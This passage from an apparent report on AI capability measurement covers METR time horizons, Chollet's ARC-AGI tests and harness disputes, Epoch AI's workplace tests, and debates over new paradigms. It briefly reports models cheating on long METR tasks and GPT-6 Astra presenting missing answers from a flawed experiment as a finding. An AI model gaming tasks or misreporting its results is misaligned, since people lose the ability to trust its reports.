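The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon of any particular model. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that about 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to more than 20 hours, so horizon estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

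ErnestScribbler (2026) examined uncertainty in how long the tasks take people in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But if METR had used stronger experts for harder tasks, that could distort the trend too.

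A doubling of the time horizon may not always represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) replaced METR's straight-line relation between a task's difficulty and the log of the time it takes people with a flexible curve. They found that, for AI systems, tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard as those that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

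Cheating also inflates results on long tasks. Metavert reports that when METR reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, it judged at least 16% of them illegitimate.

The greatest difficulty is applying the results to ordinary work. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs depend on colleagues, unwritten knowledge and goals that are hard to score. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing much shorter horizons on real work. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is a strong objection to using the chart to forecast when AI will replace researchers, but a weaker one to METR itself, which says that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that models do worse on messy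 ones.

The time horizon also doesn't measure planning alone. Kwa and colleagues attribute its growth mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, stronger logical reasoning and better use of tools. A model can finish a long debugging job by trying a fix, reading the error message and trying again, without looking far ahead. That makes it a capable agent, but a task where the first mistake is irreversible would better test whether it predicts consequences.

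METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Judgement is probably harder to train because there is no quick automatic score for it, since it may take months to find out whether a research direction was worth choosing. AlphaZero also depended on a clear score, and language models have only partly overcome that limit.

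## Generality: learning a task nobody trained the system for

AlphaZero could learn chess, Go or shogi, but it needed millions of practice games for each. A person can pick up the rules of an unfamiliar board game in ten minutes and play sensibly the same evening. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that tests of AI should measure this difference. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills, given what it already knows and how much experience it gets.

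On this view, skill alone is a poor measure because enough built-in knowledge or training data can make a program excellent at a fixed task without making it any better at learning a new one. One of Chollet's examples is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, it took only days for players who were not champions to find ways to beat it reliably.

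### Skill, breadth and generality

For a single task, the core of Chollet's formula is

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

Chollet measures all three against the shortest program that solves the task. Prior knowledge is the share of that solution the system starts with. Experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing from the shortest program that fits the training examples.

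Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.6, and both start with 0.1 of the solution. Chollet's measure divides the difficulty by the sum of this prior knowledge and the experience each system needs. The first needs 0.2 of experience, so it scores 0.6 / 0.3, or 2. The second needs the same information repeated until its experience totals 1.1, so it scores 0.6 / 1.2, or 0.5. By this measure, the first is four times as intelligent on this task. The full definition also averages over many tasks. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because no general method finds the shortest program, so a practical test has to limit prior knowledge and experience instead.

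Breadth is the number of different things a system can do. Training a model on thousands of tasks can give it breadth, but the model may still learn the next task slowly. A child has few skills but is very good at learning new ones. Chollet argued that adding tasks to a test doesn't make it measure generality if developers know the tasks in advance and can train for each one. The tasks have to be new to the developers as well as to the system.

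The two ideas lead to different definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI). Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a definition based on breadth, in which AGI is an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. He thinks Claude Fable 5.2 almost meets it, with uneven gaps. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that runs tests based on Chollet's ideas, defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

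*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is everything people mean by the word. That seems right. Researchers can still test whether language models learn unfamiliar tasks without settling what "intelligence" means.

### One puzzle, step by step

Chollet's own test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), whose first version is now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and draw the "after" grid for a new "before" grid. A puzzle typically has two to six example pairs, with ten possible colours and grids of at most 30 by 30 squares, according to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). Typical rules include letting objects fall and removing everything except the largest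 object.

Here is an invented puzzle that combines those two rules. In the "before" grid of the first pair, a blue shape of five squares floats on the left of a black background and a red shape of two squares on the right. In the "after" grid, the red shape is gone and the blue one rests on the bottom row. The rule might be to keep the blue shape, the shape on the left or the largest shape, and then move it down to the bottom row.

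In the second pair, a blue shape of two squares is on the left and a green shape of six is on the right. Only the green shape remains, on the bottom row. This rules out "keep the blue shape" and "keep the shape on the left", so the largest shape stays.

The new grid has a red shape, a blue shape and a larger yellow one. Neither pair contained any yellow, but the rule still applies. The solver draws the yellow shape at the bottom of its own columns and leaves every other square black, and must get every square right for the answer to count as correct.

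The puzzle assumes only basic knowledge, such as that a shape moves as a whole and that shapes can differ in size. The next puzzle has a different rule, so remembering this one helps little. But someone who had practised on ten thousand puzzles about falling shapes would have much less to work out, so the same correct answer would be weaker evidence of generality.

Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98% and between them solved every one, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the Foundation's technical report on that year's contest.

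### ARC-AGI-1 and o3

Chollet thought deep learning achieved only local generalisation, which means handling new examples that resemble the training data, as when a classifier recognises a new photograph of a horse. He did not think any existing machine-learning technique could handle ARC.

The results supported Chollet for five years. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduces, Chollet wrote that o3 could adapt to new tasks in a way no earlier GPT model had, and that people would have to update their intuitions about AI.

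OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles, which gave it practice with the format. This is a reason to discount the score somewhat, because specialised training can produce high scores on ARC-AGI-1. Cognizant trained a network of 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on nothing but ARC data, and it solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles. Training and generating the answers took a little over four hours in total on one chip. The same approach scored only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2, so a lot of what it had learned did not carry over to harder puzzles.

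### ARC-AGI-2 and the 2026 competition

ARC-AGI-2, which the Foundation launched in March 2025, keeps the grids but makes the rules harder for AI. At least two members of the public with no special training solved each puzzle. The Foundation also runs a competition in which entries must work offline and, according to ARC Prize's *Leaderboard*, within a budget of $50 for 120 puzzles, or about 42 cents each.

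The best team in the 2025 ARC Prize competition scored 24.03%. Winning teams had trained their systems on hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles, which fits the view that the systems' skill came partly from extensive practice rather than general ability. ARC Prize (2025) credited much of the year's progress to refinement loops, in which a system proposes an answer, checks it and improves it, but said that AGI still needed new ideas.

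On 4 December 2026 the Foundation announced that Yi-Chia Chen's entry had scored 91.25% on the private puzzles. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that hers was one of four teams to pass 85%, the Grand Prize threshold. According to the winning team's press release (FinanzNachrichten, 2026), 3,543 teams took part and Chen's system used open-source AI without internet access. Commercial models had already reached similar scores. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* lists 95% for GPT-6 Astra and 90% for Fable 5.1.

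The competition result shows that a high score no longer requires enormous computing power at test time. It is less clear how much the systems learned from each puzzle and how much came from their earlier training. A 76-million-parameter model that its developers trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the competition's public leaderboard. This suggests that narrow training can account for part of the score, though the model was still far behind the winner.

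### ARC-AGI-3: games without instructions

The first two versions give the solver all the evidence at once, but in ARC-AGI-3, which the Foundation launched on 25 March 2026, the player has to find it. The test consists of 135 turn-based games with several levels each and no stated rules or goal. A player presses a button, sees what changes, and has to work out how the game behaves and what counts as winning.

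Scores depend on how many actions a player uses. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the score for a completed level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1, and later levels count for more. If the human baseline is 10 actions, an AI that takes 20 scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Thinking between actions costs nothing. The formula therefore measures something close to Chollet's experience, and squaring the ratio punishes systems that try everything.

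The baseline at launch was the second-best of ten first-time players, so an ordinary person would score well below 100%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, put human scores above 90%, but OpenAI estimated from the Foundation's game logs, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the average tester scored 48%. Someone who finished every level with about 44% more actions than the baseline player would get that score.

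Every leading model scored below 1% at launch. The Foundation then studied 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* summarises the study. In one game, Opus worked out by its fourth action that one button rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint, but it never combined these facts into a plan to line up the container and then pour. GPT-5.5 decided that another game, which was about combinations of keys, might be Breakout, the arcade game with a paddle and bricks. Both mistakes support the view that these models relied on familiar patterns and did not build a working world model.

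Scores then rose quickly. The table shows results on the Foundation's games with its standard harness. It also includes results with a harness that uses the developer's own memory features, where the Foundation has reported them.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
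| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares Astra with about 500 members of the public. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median is an easier standard than the second-best player, but the result still contradicts ARC Prize's prediction that AI would need much more exploration than people even when it solved a game. Once a leading model has worked out how a game behaves, it usually finishes about as efficiently as a person.

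Astra's notes help explain how it did this. It recorded objects, positions and rules in a compact shorthand and used that shorthand to write plans several moves long. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, these included a route finder, a model of the moving patrols and a program that compared predictions with what happened. This is a world model in the report's sense, although part of it was in code outside the network, as in some proposed neurosymbolic designs.

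The action count does not measure cost. Astra's best run cost $18,817 and covered fewer than the full 135 games, so it cost more than $139 a game. The Foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

### What the harness keeps between moves

The dispute over the two scores began in July, when OpenAI looked into why GPT-5.6 Sol did so badly. The standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action but kept its past moves and some brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

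OpenAI ran the model again with two settings from its own products. One kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next. The other, compaction, summarised a conversation when it grew too long instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

By September the Foundation was reporting results for both arrangements. In its standard harness, a model carries forward whatever notes it writes. The "provider adapter" instead preserves the model's private reasoning, which the Foundation can't read, and uses compaction. Neither setup contains information about the games.

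The gap arguably counts against the model, because the standard harness supplies everything needed to solve each game. Deciding what to remember is part of learning, and the Foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to do it under these conditions. Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% shows that notes can be enough for most of the test. A common harness also makes companies easier to compare. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that some researchers objected to Astra's 99.9% because rival developers can't use OpenAI's adapter.

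On the other hand, a person who plays these games remembers what they were thinking a moment ago. To match the standard harness, we would have to erase the player's memory after every move and leave them only a notebook. Developers also train and sell the models with these memory features, so the standard harness tests a setup few customers use. It may also have treated companies unequally. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* notes a dispute over whether the Foundation tested OpenAI's model through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered.

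Chollet's answer was to ban any harness built for the test or given knowledge of its format, but to allow general settings available to every customer, provided that the Foundation reports settings and costs. An earlier experiment with Duke University shows why he would ban such harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 was tested with a hand-designed harness, into which people had built what they learned from playing one game. It scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

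The adapter is different because it helps on games that nobody prepared for. Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort also suggest that memory was the main obstacle. With the standard harness, its score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at the maximum, but with the adapter it was at least 96.7% at every setting. The gap therefore reflects a weakness in Astra's note-taking much more than in its ability to learn a new game. The 99.9% score is the better measure of whether a current system can learn an unfamiliar game.

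Training on similar games could explain part of the rise from under 1% to nearly 100% in six months. Keeping the test games private stops a company from training on them, but it can still invent thousands of similar games and train on those. Live Science reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's general index, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol, and did worse than Sol on customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. This is consistent with either narrow training on games or a real gain in learning without a similar gain across other kinds of tasks, and the published results aren't enough to tell which.

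### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. Graders used the standards that Epoch applies to employees, split into separate requirements (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task to the model. In October the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

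*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the November round, which covered six models. None of them met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's own index of benchmark scores.

In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models. In the maze game, the same model had written a program to compare its predictions with what happened. The difference may be that a game shows the player when a prediction is wrong, while a faulty experiment still produces results that look like data.

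Another failure was in learning from examples, the skill ARC is supposed to measure. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many samples of Epoch's graphic style and asked for a new chart. Its chart was cluttered, while an Epoch designer's was clean and simple. Unlike a grid puzzle, Epoch's style has no exact rule that a solver could infer and check against the samples.

Epoch's test has limits as evidence about generality. It measures finished work, so a model can fail because it lacks knowledge that an employee picks up over months. It also covers only one small research organisation. Meeting 65% of the requirements doesn't mean models are 65% of the way to doing the job, since the remaining requirements may be the hardest. Models are improving on the test, though. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try, and staff now partly automate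 that step.

Even so, the results fit the Foundation's own caveat that its games have fixed mechanics and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world. METR's time horizons have the same weakness. Current systems can learn an unfamiliar task quickly when the task itself reveals their mistakes, but they are much less dependable when someone has to judge the quality of the work.

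### The invention gap

The Foundation now thinks the main thing AI lacks is invention. According to Faisal, it plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 to test what it calls the invention gap, the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones. The Foundation accepts that AI can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them, and cites the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example.

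Epoch's October results only partly fit this, because models could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into runnable experiments. The boundary between applying known ideas and finding new ones is also hard to draw. Mathematicians build new arguments largely from old ones, and Claude's August result on the zeta function needed a new argument as well as a new combination of old ones. To argue that this result only applied known ideas, a critic would need to name a human discovery that did more.

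Invention is also hard to test. If a puzzle has a known answer, someone has already had the idea, and the solver only has to rediscover it. If it doesn't, testers need another way to recognise a good answer. Lean can check proofs, but a new research question or design usually needs human judges, who may disagree or take years to find out who was right.

### Is it fair to keep moving the test?

Critics can reasonably suspect that the Foundation is avoiding the awkward conclusion that AI is general. ARC-AGI-1 was supposed to measure a human-like form of general intelligence. After AI did well on it, the Foundation released a harder version, then an interactive one, and will soon release a fourth. If each test is dismissed once a machine passes it, no result could show that machines are general.

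In 2019, Chollet answered a version of the complaint that people replace tests of intelligence once machines pass them. People need general intelligence to become good at chess, so they assumed that a machine would too. Then a program won by other means, and much of the intelligence involved belonged to its programmers. Replacing the test was reasonable because it didn't measure what people thought it did.

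The Foundation has also been fairly open about its plans. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported o3's success, announced ARC-AGI-2, and promised to keep the Grand Prize open until someone scored 85% with an efficient, open-source solution. Four teams have now passed that mark. When the Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it later reported that its own prediction about action efficiency had failed.

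New tests are a fair way to find out what AI still can't do, but it is evasive to use the latest unsolved one to defend a claim that the solved ones have already refuted. In 2019 the claim was that deep learning could cope only with situations close to its training data, and the results on ARC's puzzles and games are strong evidence against it. A defender can reply that o3 and Astra are more than the deep learning of 2019, because they write out their reasoning, learn from checked answers and keep notes. ARC Prize ranks the arrival of reasoning systems with the invention of language models. But those systems are still large neural networks, and most of what changed is how developers train them and what they let them write down.

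## Whether today's deep learning will be surpassed

Whether changes of that size amount to a new paradigm, meaning a new basic recipe for leading AI systems, depends on how we define the current one. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe today's recipe in *From AGI to ASI*. Developers pretrain a large transformer to predict human data, train it further on instructions and with reinforcement learning, and then fix its weights. In use, the model is helped by written reasoning, retrieved documents and tools.

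Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, distinguish two ways this recipe could change. In an evolution of the paradigm, developers keep the recipe and add to it, for example by giving models a working memory or letting them learn after release. In a paradigm shift, they replace a basic part of it, for example with a completely new architecture or a new way of optimising a network. Their examples of shifts include pretraining by reinforcement learning, explicit world models, and chips that imitate the brain's spiking neurons. Genewein and colleagues count a change as an evolution if a large community is already pursuing it with leading models, so the distinction depends partly on what researchers are already working on.

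### Were reasoning models a breakthrough?

Reasoning models are a hard case for this distinction. By the DeepMind definition they are an evolution, because o1 and its successors are still transformers that developers pretrain on human text and release with fixed weights. Developers added reinforcement learning on checkable answers and gave the models more time to write before answering, but neither change required a new kind of network.

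They look more like a breakthrough when judged by what they can do. Bengio, in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, said that they overcame barriers in reasoning, programming and abstraction that he and others had expected to last many more years. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told University of Toronto Magazine that in 2019 he would have said deep learning could do amazing things but couldn't reason.

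Reasoning models were a breakthrough in ability, but their design extended existing deep learning. Someone who predicted in 2019 that reasoning would require a further idea was right, but would have been wrong to predict that it would require abandoning deep learning.

The paradigm can also change gradually. Genewein and colleagues count pretraining by reinforcement learning as a paradigm shift, but they also report that the later training stages, which often use reinforcement learning on artificial tasks, have started to use as much computing as pretraining, or more. If that share keeps growing, developers could end up with a different paradigm without having switched to it in any particular year.

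### The sceptics' argument

Most arguments that deep learning needs a successor have the same form:

1. General intelligence requires some ability X.
2. Today's systems lack X.
3. More scale and gradual improvement will not supply X.
4. So general intelligence requires a new paradigm.

Sceptics of deep learning usually focus on showing that current systems lack some ability, such as planning. To conclude that a new paradigm is needed, they must also show that gradual improvement won't supply that ability. This is much harder, because today's systems would fail in the same way whether the remedy was a new paradigm or another year of training.

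The forum post *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six candidates for X: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Its claim that language models have made no progress on any of them is too strong, since METR attributes much of the growth in time horizons to greater reliability, and models now learn games that nobody prepared them for. The argument is more convincing when it focuses on one ability at a time.

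### Learning from little data

LeCun's main example is a teenager who learns to drive in a few hours. In Seoul, he added that no robot can match what a 10-year-old can do without training, according to The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). He takes this as a sign that the real world, unlike language, is not easy to model.

Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that its writer needed 50 supervised hours behind the wheel to qualify for a Florida licence. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is 1,500 miles. Waymo's self-driving software has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, over 100,000 times as many, and billions more in simulation.

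This comparison leaves out most of the teenager's training, though. A new driver has spent sixteen years seeing, moving and predicting what other people will do, with a brain that evolution adapted to those tasks. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told the same news site that people may be better only at learning what matters in the human world, not at learning in general. Pretraining gives language models a similar head start on some tasks, which may be why GPT-6 Astra could learn most levels of an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than the median person.

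Robots may lack this head start because they lack the right data, in which case a new design would face the same shortage. Oliver Cameron, whose company Odyssey builds world models, told the publication Transformer that current general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019. Improving them will take much more data, and start-ups are paying people to wear cameras on their foreheads while they cook and do laundry. That a teenager can learn to drive in 50 hours is good evidence that machines need far more practice than people at physical tasks, but weak evidence for any particular replacement for today's deep learning, since none of the rival designs the article describes has learned to drive that quickly either.

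### Learning after release

A language model's weights stop changing when its training ends. LeCun objects that such models work within a fixed context window (the amount of text they can process at once) and learn nothing from new experience, according to The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. An employee who learns in March that a client hates phone calls still knows it in June, but a model starts each new conversation without that knowledge unless the software running it has saved a note.

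Notes can do a lot, as the results on ARC-AGI-3 show, but they have to fit into the context window, and some skills are hard to write down. Epoch's designers probably could not put into words everything that makes one of their charts look right. A model could store such skills by changing its weights during use, but training a network on new material can damage what it learned before, which is called catastrophic forgetting.

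Sceptics have good reason to say that current models lack this ability, and Genewein and colleagues agree that human-level AI would need it. But they classify it as an evolution of the current paradigm. If developers found a safe way to update a transformer's weights every night, the weights would no longer be fixed, but nearly everything else about the model would be the same, so whether to call it a new paradigm is mostly a matter of terminology.

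### A model of the physical world

LeCun grants that language models capture the knowledge in text, images and video, but says they lack a reliable understanding of cause and effect in the physical world (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). Two experiments described in Transformer bear on whether a network that learns to predict sequences can form a world model at all.

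In the first, from 2022, researchers trained an early relative of GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or telling it the rules. The network's internal activity came to represent which discs were where, and the network used this to choose moves. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a different position, its predictions changed to moves that were legal in the new position. Many of the open models failed this kind of test when researchers looked for planned rhymes.

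The second is the New York taxi study, whose model handled detours badly. The map that the researchers reconstructed from its outputs contained nonsensical routes and physically impossible streets.

The Othello result refutes the claim that predicting the next item in a sequence can never produce a world model. The taxi result shows that excellent predictions don't guarantee a good world model. A plausible reason is that Othello has 64 squares and strict rules, and the training games covered an enormous variety of positions, while taxi journeys repeat the usual routes. If so, the quality of a network's world model depends heavily on how varied its training data are.

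This doesn't refute LeCun's claim about reliability, but it makes that claim a weaker argument for a new paradigm. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether reliable world models will emerge from training or developers will have to build them into AI agents.

### Sound deduction

Some researchers think that the problem lies in what developers ask training to achieve. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, argue that a system trained to do well on average will never reason reliably. Let ℓ(x) be 0 if a system answers question x correctly and 1 if it does not. Statistical learning, the standard approach, tries to minimise

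E[ℓ(x)]

the average over questions like those in the training data. Exact learning tries to minimise

max ℓ(x)

the worst result over every well-formed question. A system that answers 999,999 questions in a million correctly has an average loss of 0.000001 but an exact loss of 1, the worst possible.

A network can reach zero average loss on the kind of inputs it was trained on without learning the task. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, describes a simple network trained to copy binary numbers. All its training examples are even, so they all end in 0. The network copies new even numbers perfectly, but given 0011 it typically returns 0010, because the last digit was always 0 in training.

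György and colleagues prove that this can happen even with very simple rules. A statistical learner tends to pick up a shortcut unless someone tailors it to the problem or it gets an extremely large number of examples, and their result covers transformers trained with the usual gradient methods. They also note that developers keep finding new failures and adding training data to fix them. They see this as a sign that developers want exactness but are using a method that doesn't aim for it.

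Passing a model's answers to a checker doesn't meet the standard of exact learning, which demands the right answer every time. If Claude wrote a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and Lean's kernel accepted it, the proof would be sound, however unreliable Claude may be on average. But while a checker prevents a system from giving a wrong answer, it may leave the system with no answer at all.

General intelligence probably does not require guaranteed correctness. People make mistakes in arithmetic and logic, and mathematicians sometimes publish proofs that turn out to be wrong. György and colleagues mean an intelligence capable of sound deduction, which makes the first premise true almost by definition. But in a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), only 37.4% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that a process must guarantee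 correct results to count as reasoning. Exactness would be extremely valuable in a system that calculates taxes or controls a reactor. That is a reason to build it into such systems, but it does not show that general intelligence depends on exactness.

### Invention

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who co-founded the start-up Unreasonable Labs, compares a language model to a net. More data and weights make the mesh finer, he told Transformer, but some holes always remain. He thinks a language model on its own can recombine what it has stored but can't form a truly new idea, because its weights don't change after training. His company combines language models with explicit structures of concepts that can change during use.

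Its early demonstration doesn't help his case much. An engineer asked the company's system to design a sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and it proposed layers of scales like those on a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's writer and her editor each gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them. Scientists had also been publishing papers on such structures for decades.

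Fixed weights restrict a model less than Cao suggests, because the model can define a new concept in its own text and then reason with it, as a mathematician does on paper. Claude's August result on the zeta function needed an argument that nobody had made before. Of the five abilities, invention is the one current systems most clearly have to some degree. They are weaker at judging which new ideas are worth pursuing.

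### The argument from scale

The opposing argument starts from the history of AI. In a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that general methods that exploit more computing power had repeatedly beaten methods that build in human knowledge. In 2020 the writer Gwern Branwen defended the scaling hypothesis, the stronger claim that training larger networks on more data is enough to produce increasingly general abilities.

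Genewein and colleagues offer one explanation for Sutton's pattern, which is that intelligence is largely search. Learning searches through possible models of the data, and planning searches through possible futures, so more computing power allows more search. But they add that brute-force search fails on almost every realistic problem, including chess, and that progress comes from searching more efficiently. AlphaZero, for example, beat Stockfish while examining far fewer positions.

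Each year, by one estimate, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending grows by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about 3. Together, these multiply effective computing by about 11 each year (1.5 × 2.5 × 3). Most of the gain from algorithms has come from many small changes, not from rare breakthroughs like the transformer.

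The return on that growth is regular but modest. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that a model's prediction error falls by a constant fraction each time developers double an important input. If error is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is the amount of computing, then ten times as much computing multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, an 11% fall. Another 11% fall requires a hundred times the original amount of computing. The formula doesn't predict which abilities a given fall in error will bring.

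Marcus objected in 2020 that Sutton's examples (games, object recognition and speech) were problems with clear limits, unlike common sense. The objection is much weaker now that language models handle conversation, programming and office work. A narrower version still holds, because reinforcement learning has brought the largest gains where a program can check the answer, and progress on judgement has been slower.

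High-quality text is also running out. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that language models will have used up the stock of public human writing sometime between 2026 and 2032. Developers can generate artificial data or let models practise, but nobody knows whether that can fully replace human text.

Sutton does not think his essay supports language models. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they learn to imitate people instead of learning from their own experience, and he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them. On this reading, human text is another form of built-in human knowledge, and a method that doesn't rely on it will eventually work better at scale.

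### How earlier forecasts turned out

Both camps have made predictions that we can now check. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, represents the optimists in the table below. His forecast comes from an October 2024 essay, and *Startups and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really ‘coming into view’* (Barfield, 2025) presents it as a prediction about AGI.

| Forecast | Situation in December 2026 |
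|---|---|
| Marcus, 2020: systems that don't reason over detailed internal models of the world will "forever resemble GPT-2" | Language models solve open problems in mathematics but still make mistakes on ordinary work |
| LeCun, 2022: language models lack the capacity for planning | Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 hard planning tasks, and a competition-winning planner solved 234 |
| Amodei, 2024: powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" | In November, none of six recent models met the standard Epoch applies to its employees |
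| Expert panel, 2025: a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 | Claude and a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis in November |

Marcus tested GPT-2 with questions that require keeping track of a simple situation. When six frogs sat on a log, two left and three joined, GPT-2's continuation put the number at seventeen. He argued that more data and better architectures would help somewhat, but that AI needed a more fundamental rethink, with explicit knowledge and reasoning built in. The systems that now solve far harder problems came mainly from more data and computing and further training.

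His prediction was conditional, so a defender can say that large networks have since formed the internal models he asked for. The Othello experiment gives this some support. But if so, he was wrong about how to get them, because nobody designed the network's representation of the board. His 2018 complaint that deep learning was data-hungry and brittle has held up better, as has his warning that people could not count on such systems when circumstances differ from the training data.

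LeCun has since emphasized the physical world more than planning. That is a reasonable response to new results, but it also means that he keeps replacing forecasts he would have to give up with ones that nobody can test yet.

The optimists' record is not much better. Amodei said only that powerful AI "could" arrive by 2026, which no outcome would strictly refute. Extrapolations of METR's chart overestimated how fast OpenAI's internal time horizon would grow. Companies with large budgets have also produced disappointing models. In *Expensive new evidence that scaling is not all you need*, Marcus describes two failed experiments on scaling, citing a Meta model that fell short of Mark Zuckerberg's hopes and Elon Musk's admission that his company xAI was "not built right first time around". These cases show that money isn't enough, but other companies were scaling successfully in the same period,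 so poor execution explains the failures at least as well.

Optimists have mostly been wrong about dates, while sceptics have been wrong about what deep learning could do at all. The claim that an ability will require a new paradigm, because gradual improvement won't supply it, is a prediction of the sceptics' kind. It was wrong about mathematical reasoning and about planning with stated rules. This should lower our confidence in the claim when it is made about other abilities, though deep learning may still lack those abilities because they are harder.

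Forecasts of AGI itself deserve little trust from either side. Sarma and colleagues cite a limited historical dataset in which forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they were asked. Experts know a lot about AI, but none has a track record of predicting AGI, because it has never happened.

### What researchers expect

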